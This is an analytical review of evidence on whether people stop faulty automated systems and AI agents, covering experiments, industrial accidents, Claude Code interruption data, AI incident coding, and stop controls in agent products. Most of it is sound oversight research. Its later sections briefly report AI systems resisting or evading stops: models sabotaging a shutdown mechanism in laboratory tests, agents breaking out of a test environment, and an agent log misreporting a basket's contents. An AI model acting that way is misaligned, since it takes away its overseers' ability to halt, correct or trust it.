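More information led to fewer unsafe approvals. Rearranging the same information may have reduced them further, but after statistical adjustment the effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Those who used either of the two fullest prompts rated their workload about 60% higher than those who saw only a short description.

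In ordinary work, far fewer than half of an agent's requests will be unsafe. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 are, and that people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the experiment. With the best prompt in place of the short description, people would catch about 31 more of the unsafe requests, but they would also refuse about 580 more harmless ones and, at the median times, spend about 47 more hours reading. The change is worthwhile if letting one unsafe request through is worse than about 19 needless refusals and the loss of an hour and a half of someone's time. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also read less carefully than the volunteers did.

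Setting rules in advance can spare people from making so many decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an AI model to review them. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

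The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action and 15 points less than the AI reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. Of the 245 unwanted actions in this group, 148 went ahead, and people had personally approved 133 of those. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included.

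Oddly, people approved more of the same unwanted actions after setting rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but this is a guess, because the three designs differed in several ways and Yan did not test each difference separately. The result suggests that a written policy on when to stop an agent may do little if it mostly tells staff to use their judgement.

Outside experiments, people also get tired of prompts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. So if staff approved an agent's last thousand requests,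 their manager can't conclude that they checked them.

### Finding faults in finished work

Many people see an agent's work only when it is done. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people who knew Python supervised a coding agent. Each participant had six tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two, made a mistake that caused an automatic check to fail in two, and wrote incorrect code that passed the check in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

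In the first round of three tasks, participants found and fixed 10 of the 36 hidden faults (28%). The researchers then told them how well their solutions had worked, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). The feedback probably helped, but practice may have too, and there was no comparison group without feedback. The share of faults fixed varied between tasks, from 8% to 75%.

Participants who missed a fault rarely suspected one. In 34 of 43 such cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a serious problem for any stop right, because the stopping threshold matters only once a person thinks a fault is possible. If the clerk feels sure that the payments are correct, she will not press the button even if a false stop carries no penalty.

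A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults (50%) that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Over the whole session, people fixed hidden faults about equally often before and after seeing a failed check, which also suggests that seeing one had no lasting effect.

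Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. An accounts department might therefore do better to choose an experienced bookkeeper, rather than its most enthusiastic AI user, to watch the invoice agent.

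A clearer record of the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants each. In the first, one participant who was using the agent to order a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

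The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, people found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. That study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. In the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, which suggests that an agent's log can reassure people without helping them find the mistake.

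### What simulations leave out

These experiments provide little evidence about what people do when they see a fault in an agent's work but are afraid to act on it. No participant's manager had bought the agent, and no colleague had to do the work by hand after a refusal. In the medical trials, a student who defied the surgeon did not have to work for him the next day. People may therefore object more readily in a simulation than at work. They may also be less careful, because no real patient is at risk and no company loses money. These biases work in opposite directions, and the experiments can't show which is larger.

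The experiments also leave out pay and job security. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no wages at stake and no quota of requests to process by the end of the day. None of the four experiments with agents measured how often people halt an agent partway through its work, which is harder than answering a prompt because the person has to choose when to intervene.

The experiments may differ most from real work in how often faults occur. Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a fault, as did seven of the 18 actions in Yan's. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers each saw six unsafe requests in a session of about 20 minutes. If one payment in 10,000 is bad, a clerk who approves 50 a day would see a bad one about once a year.

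## Accident investigations where people could have stopped and did not

Unlike experiments, accident investigations cover decisions where the danger and the expense were real, and investigators can often question the people who made them.

A missed stop can have four causes, which correspond to the first four steps of a stop: people don't recognize the danger, they lack the authority to stop, they are unwilling to act, or they have no device or procedure that can halt things in time. An employer has to know which cause it is dealing with, because a promise not to punish anyone for stopping doesn't help a person who has no means of doing so.

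### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea about 125 miles north-east of Aberdeen, exploded and burned on the night of 6 July 1988. *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) puts the number of deaths at 167. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept pumping oil for some time after the first explosions.

The platforms shared a pipeline network, which a US National Academies workshop report describes as more than 200 miles long and under constant pressure. Oil from the neighbouring platforms joined Piper's at a junction on its way to shore, so their pumping could help keep the fire going.

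The managers of the Claymore and Tartan platforms could have stopped their pumps. According to BTW Media, each operator controlled shutdown on its own platforms, and Piper's manager had no direct control over the others. The first explosions also cut communications between the platforms, which delayed the shutdowns, according to the anonymous blog moonmetrix. The managers who could stop the pumps therefore couldn't ask the people on Piper how bad the fire was. Shutdowns were also expensive. Piper alone produced oil worth about $5 million a day at its peak in 1979, though the delay doesn't prove that money influenced anyone.

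A faster stop would have prevented only part of the destruction. According to the blog, closing the oil lines would probably have made a difference, but nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time. Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that the gas line to Tartan ruptured about 20 minutes after the first explosion and at first released about three tonnes of gas a second. Half an hour later a second line ruptured and destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its crew and six men they had just pulled from the sea.

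Even a partial saving could have justified a quick stop. Sylvester-Evans expected the disaster to cost more than £1 billion. Suppose a prompt shutdown would have saved a twentieth of that, or £50 million, and a needless one would have cost £3 million. The chance of disaster needed to justify stopping would still have been under 6%, without counting any lives.

BTW Media concludes that connected platforms needed explicit, rehearsed rules for a major accident on a neighbouring platform. With a rule such as "shut down if a connected platform explodes and stops answering", the managers would not have had to make a judgement without the information it required. Piper's operator, Occidental, accepted the recommendations of Lord Cullen's public inquiry and promised to carry out any within its authority, according to Oil & Gas Journal (1990).

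### Deepwater Horizon and the survey a month earlier

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing a well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas flowed into it unnoticed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reports 11 deaths and 17 injuries. About 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*.

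The offshore regulator's investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings among the contributing causes, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Unmanaged Risk in the Gulf* (2011). They also faulted BP, which was leasing the rig, for making critical decisions without a formal risk assessment. PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* reports that they thought complacency might have kept crew members from recognising the scope of the crisis or from shutting down. Failing to recognise a crisis and failing to shut down are separate problems for an employer, because a crew that has misread the signs needs better instruments or a second opinion, while one that has read them correctly and carries on needs a reason to stop.

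People often cite a survey from the month before the accident as evidence that the crew was too frightened to act. The rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned it from Lloyd's Register, and two inspectors visited from 12 to 16 March. They held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman LLP. Allan Chernoff (2010) reported for CNN that only 46.3% of participants felt they could report, without fear of reprisal, a risky situation they had caused themselves, for example by damaging equipment.

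Energy Voice reports that about 54% of respondents on this rig feared reprisals, compared with 43% across the four Transocean rigs in the survey. The 54% seems to be everyone outside the 46.3%, so it may include people who weren't sure. If only about 40 people answered, chance could easily explain the gap between this rig and the average.

The question was also about admitting a mistake, which is different from stopping a job. The survey's summary tied the fear specifically to reports of dropped objects. A worker who queries a pressure reading, unlike one who reports dropping a wrench, usually isn't admitting a mistake. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes another finding from the same survey, that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on anything "within the immediate control of the rig". The survey is valuable because the crew answered it before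 the accident, without hindsight. It shows that many of them feared blame for their own errors, but it is weak evidence that fear stopped anyone from halting work on 20 April.

The blowout preventer, a valve assembly on the seabed that should have sealed the well as a last resort, also failed. A crew that decided to stop late in the evening could therefore have lost control of the well even if it did everything right.

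New federal rules after the Deepwater Horizon accident included stop-work authority. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) judged their provisions for worker participation insufficient. The rules did not provide for safety representatives elected by workers or require contractors to take part. The lack of a contractor requirement is a large gap offshore, since 79 of the 126 people on Deepwater Horizon worked for Transocean, BP's contractor. The board also examined how the new authority affected workers' liability.

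### The Chevron refinery in Richmond

On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe on a unit that processes crude oil. The unit kept running while firefighters tried to strip the insulation from the pipe. The pipe ruptured, and the escaping hydrocarbons formed a cloud that caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* reports that about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks. It lists employees' reluctance to use their stop-work authority among the contributing causes of the accident.

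Chevron's policy gave every individual the authority and responsibility to stop unsafe work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) describes workers who were uncomfortable removing the insulation while the pipe was leaking, and some who recommended shutting down the unit. None of them formally invoked the policy. One told investigators, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suspected that the leak was higher up than the managers believed and suggested stopping to think again. Operations management answered that this was an emergency and the job had to be done right then. The worker dropped the suggestion, explaining, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

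Both workers had recognised the danger, and the refinery had the means to shut the unit down, so the remaining explanation is that they were unwilling to act. The first worker's reason, however, comes close to a lack of authority. A policy that lets anyone shut the unit down changes very little if everyone on the scene believes that the head operator decides.

The same workforce used the policy successfully in other situations. The board mentions stops for skipped procedure steps, wrong protective equipment and unsafe weather. In those cases a worker could usually point to a rule, and the interruption was small. Shutting down a crude unit costs far more, and nobody could point to a rule about how bad a leak had to be to justify a shutdown.

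The board recommended writing that rule, with criteria fixed in advance, so that the people at a leak only have to check whether the leak meets them. Chevron has since adopted a leak response protocol. Like the procedures that helped workers in the gas industry's focus groups, it should make a stop easier to defend. But the board offers no evidence that the protocol has made anyone shut down a unit sooner, and criteria can only cover hazards that someone has foreseen.

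The pipe's history shows how written criteria can fail. Inspections in 2011 indicated that the pipe would become thinner than the refinery's alert level before the next planned shutdown in 2016. An engineer had calculated a much lower safe minimum for a short section of pipe, but an inspector misunderstood the calculation and applied that minimum to the whole line. The refinery lowered the alert level and left the pipe in service. Its procedure included numerical criteria but did not require several people to review such a change.

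Stop-work authority can also give a company someone to blame. After a fire killed four workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in California in 1999, managers said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that good planning beforehand prevents more accidents than stop-work authority, because once work starts, contractors are waiting and a worker who wants to stop may have to contradict a supervisor.

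After the Richmond fire, the board nevertheless urged California to give refinery workers and their representatives the authority to stop work they considered unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. California's eventual rule allows only the operator in charge to shut down a unit, so under that rule the worker who walked away would have been right to think the decision was somebody else's.

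### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made trades that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program was ordinary software, but its fault resembled that of an AI agent that keeps paying the same invoices.

The program, called SMARS, took a customer's order and split it into smaller ones, which it sent to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, explains how it went wrong:

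1. Knight had stopped using an old function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
3. In July 2012 it installed a new function that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On 1 August, orders for the new function reached the eighth server and turned on Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer knew when to stop.

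In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight's staff had two chances to notice the problem. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Then, at the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from.

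Senior staff therefore knew something was wrong while the losses were still growing. But Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new function from the seven servers where it was working properly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

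Stopping SMARS required much less knowledge than repairing it, since nobody had to know what Power Peg was. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. Suppose that a needless halt would have cost Knight $1 million and a justified one would have prevented $300 million of losses. Halting would then have been worthwhile if the chance that it was justified exceeded about 0.3%, and once the account was visibly filling up, that chance must have been far higher. When a system is fast, a team that insists on finding the fault first will usually stop it too late.

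Knight could also have stopped SMARS automatically. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had not linked the overflowing account to any limit that could block new orders. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. It fixed that system but did not consider whether others could fail in a similar way.

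The order does not show whether anyone hesitated out of fear. The regulator had to decide whether the firm's controls met a rule, so it had little reason to record who had proposed disconnecting SMARS or who could have approved it. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. According to the SEC (2013), it paid $12 million in the first case under that rule. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, how it responds to incidents.

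### The escalator at Davis station

When Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at Davis station in February 2026, the riders who passed him could have stopped it without fearing an employer. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked by before someone phoned the emergency services after roughly 18 minutes. The call brought a transit employee, who pressed the stop button more than 22 minutes after the fall, according to Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call*.

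The caller recognised an emergency, yet the escalator ran for about four more minutes. Fear of getting involved doesn't easily explain this, since the caller phoned for help. The caller may not have noticed the stop button, or may have thought it was for staff. Braddish's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority, which told the public afterwards that anyone may press it.

The other riders may not have understood what they were seeing. It was shortly before 5 am, and a man lying at the foot of an escalator could look drunk or asleep. The first responders gave him Narcan, which reverses opioid overdoses, so they had considered an explanation other than strangulation. The district attorney's investigation was still open in May, and without interviews we can only guess at the riders' reasons.

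The rider who stopped the same escalator on 31 July may have had an easier task. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider was ahead of the victim on the escalator. The rider therefore probably realised at once that she was caught, while people who came upon McCluskey later had not seen him fall. The woman escaped with a hand injury, and Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that the transit authority praised the rider. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the stop buttons as they approach, so that they don't have to search for one in an emergency.

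### Stops that nobody investigates

In Washington, a passenger with a pushcart fell backwards on a rising escalator, and the station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds later. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) covers the fall because the passenger went to hospital. If the manager had stopped the escalators in time to prevent any injury, there might have been no official account.

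Accident reports make stopping look rarer than it is. Suppose that crews at 1,000 refineries each find a dangerous leak. 900 crews shut down the unit, 95 carry on and repair the leak safely, and five carry on and the unit burns. Investigators write five reports, all about crews that did not stop. Someone who read only those reports might conclude that crews never shut down a unit, when 90% of them did.

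Investigators know the outcome and can pick out the readings that should have worried people, but a crew sees those readings among many that turn out to be harmless. In this example, carrying on led to a fire only once in 20 times. The 95 lucky crews would have learned from experience that carrying on was safe, and they might be even less inclined to stop the next time. To judge whether the "multiple warnings" on Deepwater Horizon should have stopped the job, one would want to know how often other rigs had similar warnings and finished their wells without trouble.

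Witnesses also have interests to protect. A worker may prefer to tell investigators that a manager insisted on continuing, while a manager may prefer to say that anyone could have stopped the job. The Richmond interviews are more convincing than most testimony of this kind because the workers admitted unflattering things about themselves.

### Sorting the causes

One way to identify the cause is to ask whether giving people something they may have lacked, such as permission, would have changed what happened. Permission would not have helped the riders at Davis station, because they already had it. The table applies this test to all five cases.

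| Case | Who could have stopped it | Most likely main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | The managers of Claymore and Tartan | Missing recognition, because they had lost contact with Piper | Missing authority, because Piper's manager could not shut down their platforms |
| Deepwater Horizon | The rig's crew | Missing recognition | Missing control, because the blowout preventer failed; possibly unwillingness |
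| Chevron Richmond | Anyone on site, according to the policy | Unwillingness | Doubt about who really had the authority |
| Knight Capital | Probably senior or technology staff | Missing control, because there was no procedure for a halt | Missing recognition before the market opened |
| Davis station | Any rider | Missing recognition, of the emergency or of the button | Possibly unwillingness to get involved |

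Fear of blame clearly affected someone's decision in only one of the five accidents, the Richmond fire. Most of these accidents would still have happened if employers had removed every penalty for stopping. The five are famous accidents and not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the share of missed stops that fear explains.

The categories also overlap. Someone who would find it awkward to stop a job has a motive to decide that a leak isn't so bad, and may sincerely report afterwards that there seemed to be no danger. Some of the failures to recognize danger in the table could therefore be unwillingness to stop that the people themselves did not notice. Asking them would not reveal it, as with the students in the intercom experiment.

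Removing one reason people don't stop a system may only expose another. If Knight had put a halt button on every desk, a trader who saw the account filling up would have had to decide, from a screen that was often wrong on busy days, whether to disconnect a program that handled about 1% of American share trading. Some traders would have pressed the button, but others would have waited for a manager, as the workers in Richmond did.

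## Usage logs and incident records of AI systems

The software that runs an AI agent can record each time someone interrupts the agent during ordinary use, whereas investigators usually examine a system after a serious accident. The AI company Anthropic has published figures on interruptions of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Users interrupt it often, though under much easier conditions than the accounts clerk faces.

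### Programmers who interrupt their own agent

By default, Claude Code needs its user's approval for each action. The user can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts interruptions by turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so users often have little time to step in.

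People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so people who no longer check every action may still be watching.

Anthropic attributes the increase in interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users check each step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users don't necessarily prevent more mistakes overall, because a beginner can prevent a bad action by refusing it at the prompt, without interrupting the agent.

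Automatic approval probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because it would have to make a very large difference to how often people interrupt. If the chance of an interruption depended only on whether approval was automatic, and all sessions had about the same number of turns, a rise from 5% to 9% would require people to interrupt about 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks or have a better sense of when the agent needs them. People who disliked supervising an agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

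People can intervene less often because an agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, so they may have had fewer reasons to intervene.

### What the interruptions were for

Most of these interruptions were probably not safety stops. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

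None of these groups specifically covers preventing harm, although some of the corrections must have prevented it. For example, a programmer who tells the agent it has the wrong database may be saving the company's records. The published groups cover only 68% of interruptions, and Claude may have misclassified some, since privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the sessions.

The people in this study also had little to lose by interrupting. They had set the task, could see the work, and could tell the agent to carry on a moment later. A programmer in that position can interrupt on a slight suspicion or out of impatience. The clerk did not choose the invoice agent and may have to explain to her manager why the payments were late, so she could be just as attentive as the programmer and still stop the agent far less often.

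Anthropic did not count how many turns needed an interruption or how many interruptions were justified, so the 9% is not a usage rate.

### When the agent pauses itself

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

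When an agent pauses to ask a question, the user does not have to decide to stop it, and nobody has to say it made a mistake. But these pauses help only when the agent detects that it is unsure. An agent that has wrongly classified two copies of an invoice as separate bills has no reason to ask about them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and it did not measure how many serious mistakes the pauses prevented.

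Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could see only individual actions by its customers' agents, not whole sessions. In a sample of almost a million actions, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People therefore seem to supervise individual steps less closely on the tasks that are hardest to follow.

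Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. The low average is reassuring for them, but an agent that pays suppliers will take a much higher share of irreversible actions. Even at 0.8%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would take 80 irreversible ones.

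The figures come from late 2025 and early 2026, and supervision has changed since. By August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison considered Claude Code's "auto mode" a better solution than constant approval, because people asked to click "OK" every few steps get tired of checking. As such features replace approval prompts, supervision depends more on users interrupting at the right time.

### Harmful systems that kept running

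Usage logs mostly cover work that went well or failed without causing harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by a nonprofit, covers reported harms and near misses involving AI. Perez used it to study how often anything stopped a harmful system.

Perez started with the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026 and used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately coded the other 1,400. For each incident, they read a summary and up to eight reports. Perez excluded 187 of the 1,400 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

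In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution:

- a company or other private organisation withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases;
- a government agency ordered a stop in 58;
- a court ordered one in 41;
- a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34; and
- a technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time in 32.

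This breakdown doesn't count stops by frontline staff separately. If an employee raised the alarm before a company withdrew its product, the case would appear in the first group without showing the employee's role.

The 80% figure also depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. The reason for this difference is unclear, since the harm was complete in both cases. A stricter definition would leave fewer stops, while a looser one would add withdrawals like the mall's.

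### Stops that were missing and stops that nobody used

Perez then found that a stop had been possible in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel it was missing in 506 and the technology was missing in 126.

The table groups the incidents by how independently the system acted. The numbers of stopped systems and unused stops in each row are calculated from Perez's percentages and totals.

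| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

In 47 of the 82 incidents in which an agent kept running, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 35, something needed for a stop was missing, and in 30 of those it was technology. Perez concludes that agents often lack the technical capacity to stop, and he wants the law to require it. His emphasis on missing technology makes it easy to overlook the larger number of incidents in which someone could have stopped the agent.

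The missing technology was often not a stop control either. One of Perez's examples is a Tesla that drove under a white trailer in 2016 with Autopilot on, because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky. The car had a brake pedal but lacked a sensor system that could recognise the danger in time. The robot in the mall also lacked such a system. Of the 30 technical gaps among agents, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to conclude much about an agent in an accounts department.

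Perez counts a stop as available if anyone could have activated it, including a regulator with a legal power, so an unused stop does not necessarily mean that a worker had a button and hesitated to press it. Under this broad definition, people or institutions used 241 of the 581 stops available to them, a rough usage rate of about 41%. The rate for agents was 45%.

The true rate could be much higher or lower, because it can be hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one. Suppose a company could have switched off its own harmful system, but no law required it to. One coder might label the stop available, and another might label the authority to compel it missing. The two models' labels differed in this way for 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled the label, Perez treated the stop as available, so some of the 340 may belong with the missing ones. But a company deciding whether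 to halt its own system had a stop available even if nobody could compel it. If companies could have halted the system in all 506 incidents where authority was missing, the usage rate would fall to 22%. That assumption is extreme, since some of those incidents involve fake videos on other people's platforms.

### How reliable the coding is

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

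kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For feasibility it was 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 41% of incidents. The models closed only about a third of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, but the raw agreement of 60% is low even without correcting for chance.

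The models could agree and still be wrong. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the coding in five. Where they had disagreed about an incident involving an agent or physical harm, he decided the coding himself, so the figures for agents depend heavily on one person's judgement. The models were especially unreliable at judging how autonomous a system was.

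The finding that most cases involved missing authority is weaker than it looks. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in the law. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, because no software can reliably screen out such content, the share of missing authority would fall from 80% to 28%. Perez reversed only the 78 cases that the rule had settled after a disagreement, which lowers the share to between 68% and 77%. He accepts that the result depends heavily on how one classifies such harm.

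The claim that most systems in the database kept running is much more robust. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. If Perez had resolved the contested cases the other way, the overall share without a stop would have been about 86%.

However, the database has a bias that better coding can't remove. It contains only publicly reported incidents and, like accident reports, tends to leave out stops that prevented any harm. It accepts near misses but doesn't label them consistently, so nobody knows how many it contains. It also overrepresents visible harms such as deepfakes compared with less noticeable ones such as duplicate payments. The 80% applies to reported incidents, and the share for all faults in AI systems is probably lower.

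The same bias makes another of Perez's results hard to interpret. Of the agents, 32% were stopped, compared with 23% of systems that assist a decision and 18% of those that do neither. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or such machines may be more dangerous. Regulation may also play a part. Many of the agents were vehicles, and an agency can suspend a vehicle testing permit, as California did with the self-driving company Pony.ai in 2021, but no agency issues permits for agents that process invoices.

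Perez classified only two incidents as resistance to a stop. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither closely resembles the laboratory tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The data also end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, so they don't show how common resistance is among the newest agents.

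### Stop controls in agent products

Staufer and colleagues checked the public documentation of the 30 agents in their catalogue for a way to stop each one, and found it for 20. They found no documented stop option for four agents that can run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. They also found that users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, could not easily intervene or redirect the agent after submitting a request.

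These findings cover documentation up to the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the controls, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A product may have a stop that its documentation doesn't mention, though this is little help to a user who can't find out about it. Documented stops may also not work in the middle of a run.

Some platforms on which businesses build agents have a cruder control, which stops every agent or withdraws the whole deployment. This makes a false stop more expensive. If pausing one agent costs a company 100 and a justified stop would save 5,000, the company should pause the agent once the probability of a fault reaches about 2%. If the only switch halts 40 agents at a cost of 4,000, the threshold rises to 44%. If an employee thinks there is a one in three chance of a fault and leaves that switch alone, she is making the right decision for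 the company because of how the switch is designed.

Staff also may not know that a run is in progress. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent, which then works without human involvement. For 12 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Five products have a "watch mode" that lets people follow critical actions live, but it only helps if someone is watching.

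Precise controls on a business platform may be available only to administrators. According to ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, an administrator can halt an agent by deactivating the trigger that starts it, switching off its status so that no new runs begin, or pausing it from a central console. As with Okta's kill switch, a clerk who notices a fault would first have to find the right administrator. In a survey of products, she might still count as having a stop control because the product has one.

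### What companies know about their own controls

A stop button is of little use if the company that bought the product has no procedure for using it. In 2026, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 people in auditing, security, privacy and related work. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought it could do so within an hour.

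Several articles cite the 56% figure, but they all take it from this one poll. It measures what respondents knew, so it does not show that more than half of companies can't stop their AI. A financial auditor, for example, may not know how fast the operations team could shut down a server. Of the respondents who did not choose "don't know", almost three quarters expected a halt within an hour, but nobody tested whether they were right. An hour may be quick enough for an agent that orders stationery, but Knight Capital's trading software lost the company more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

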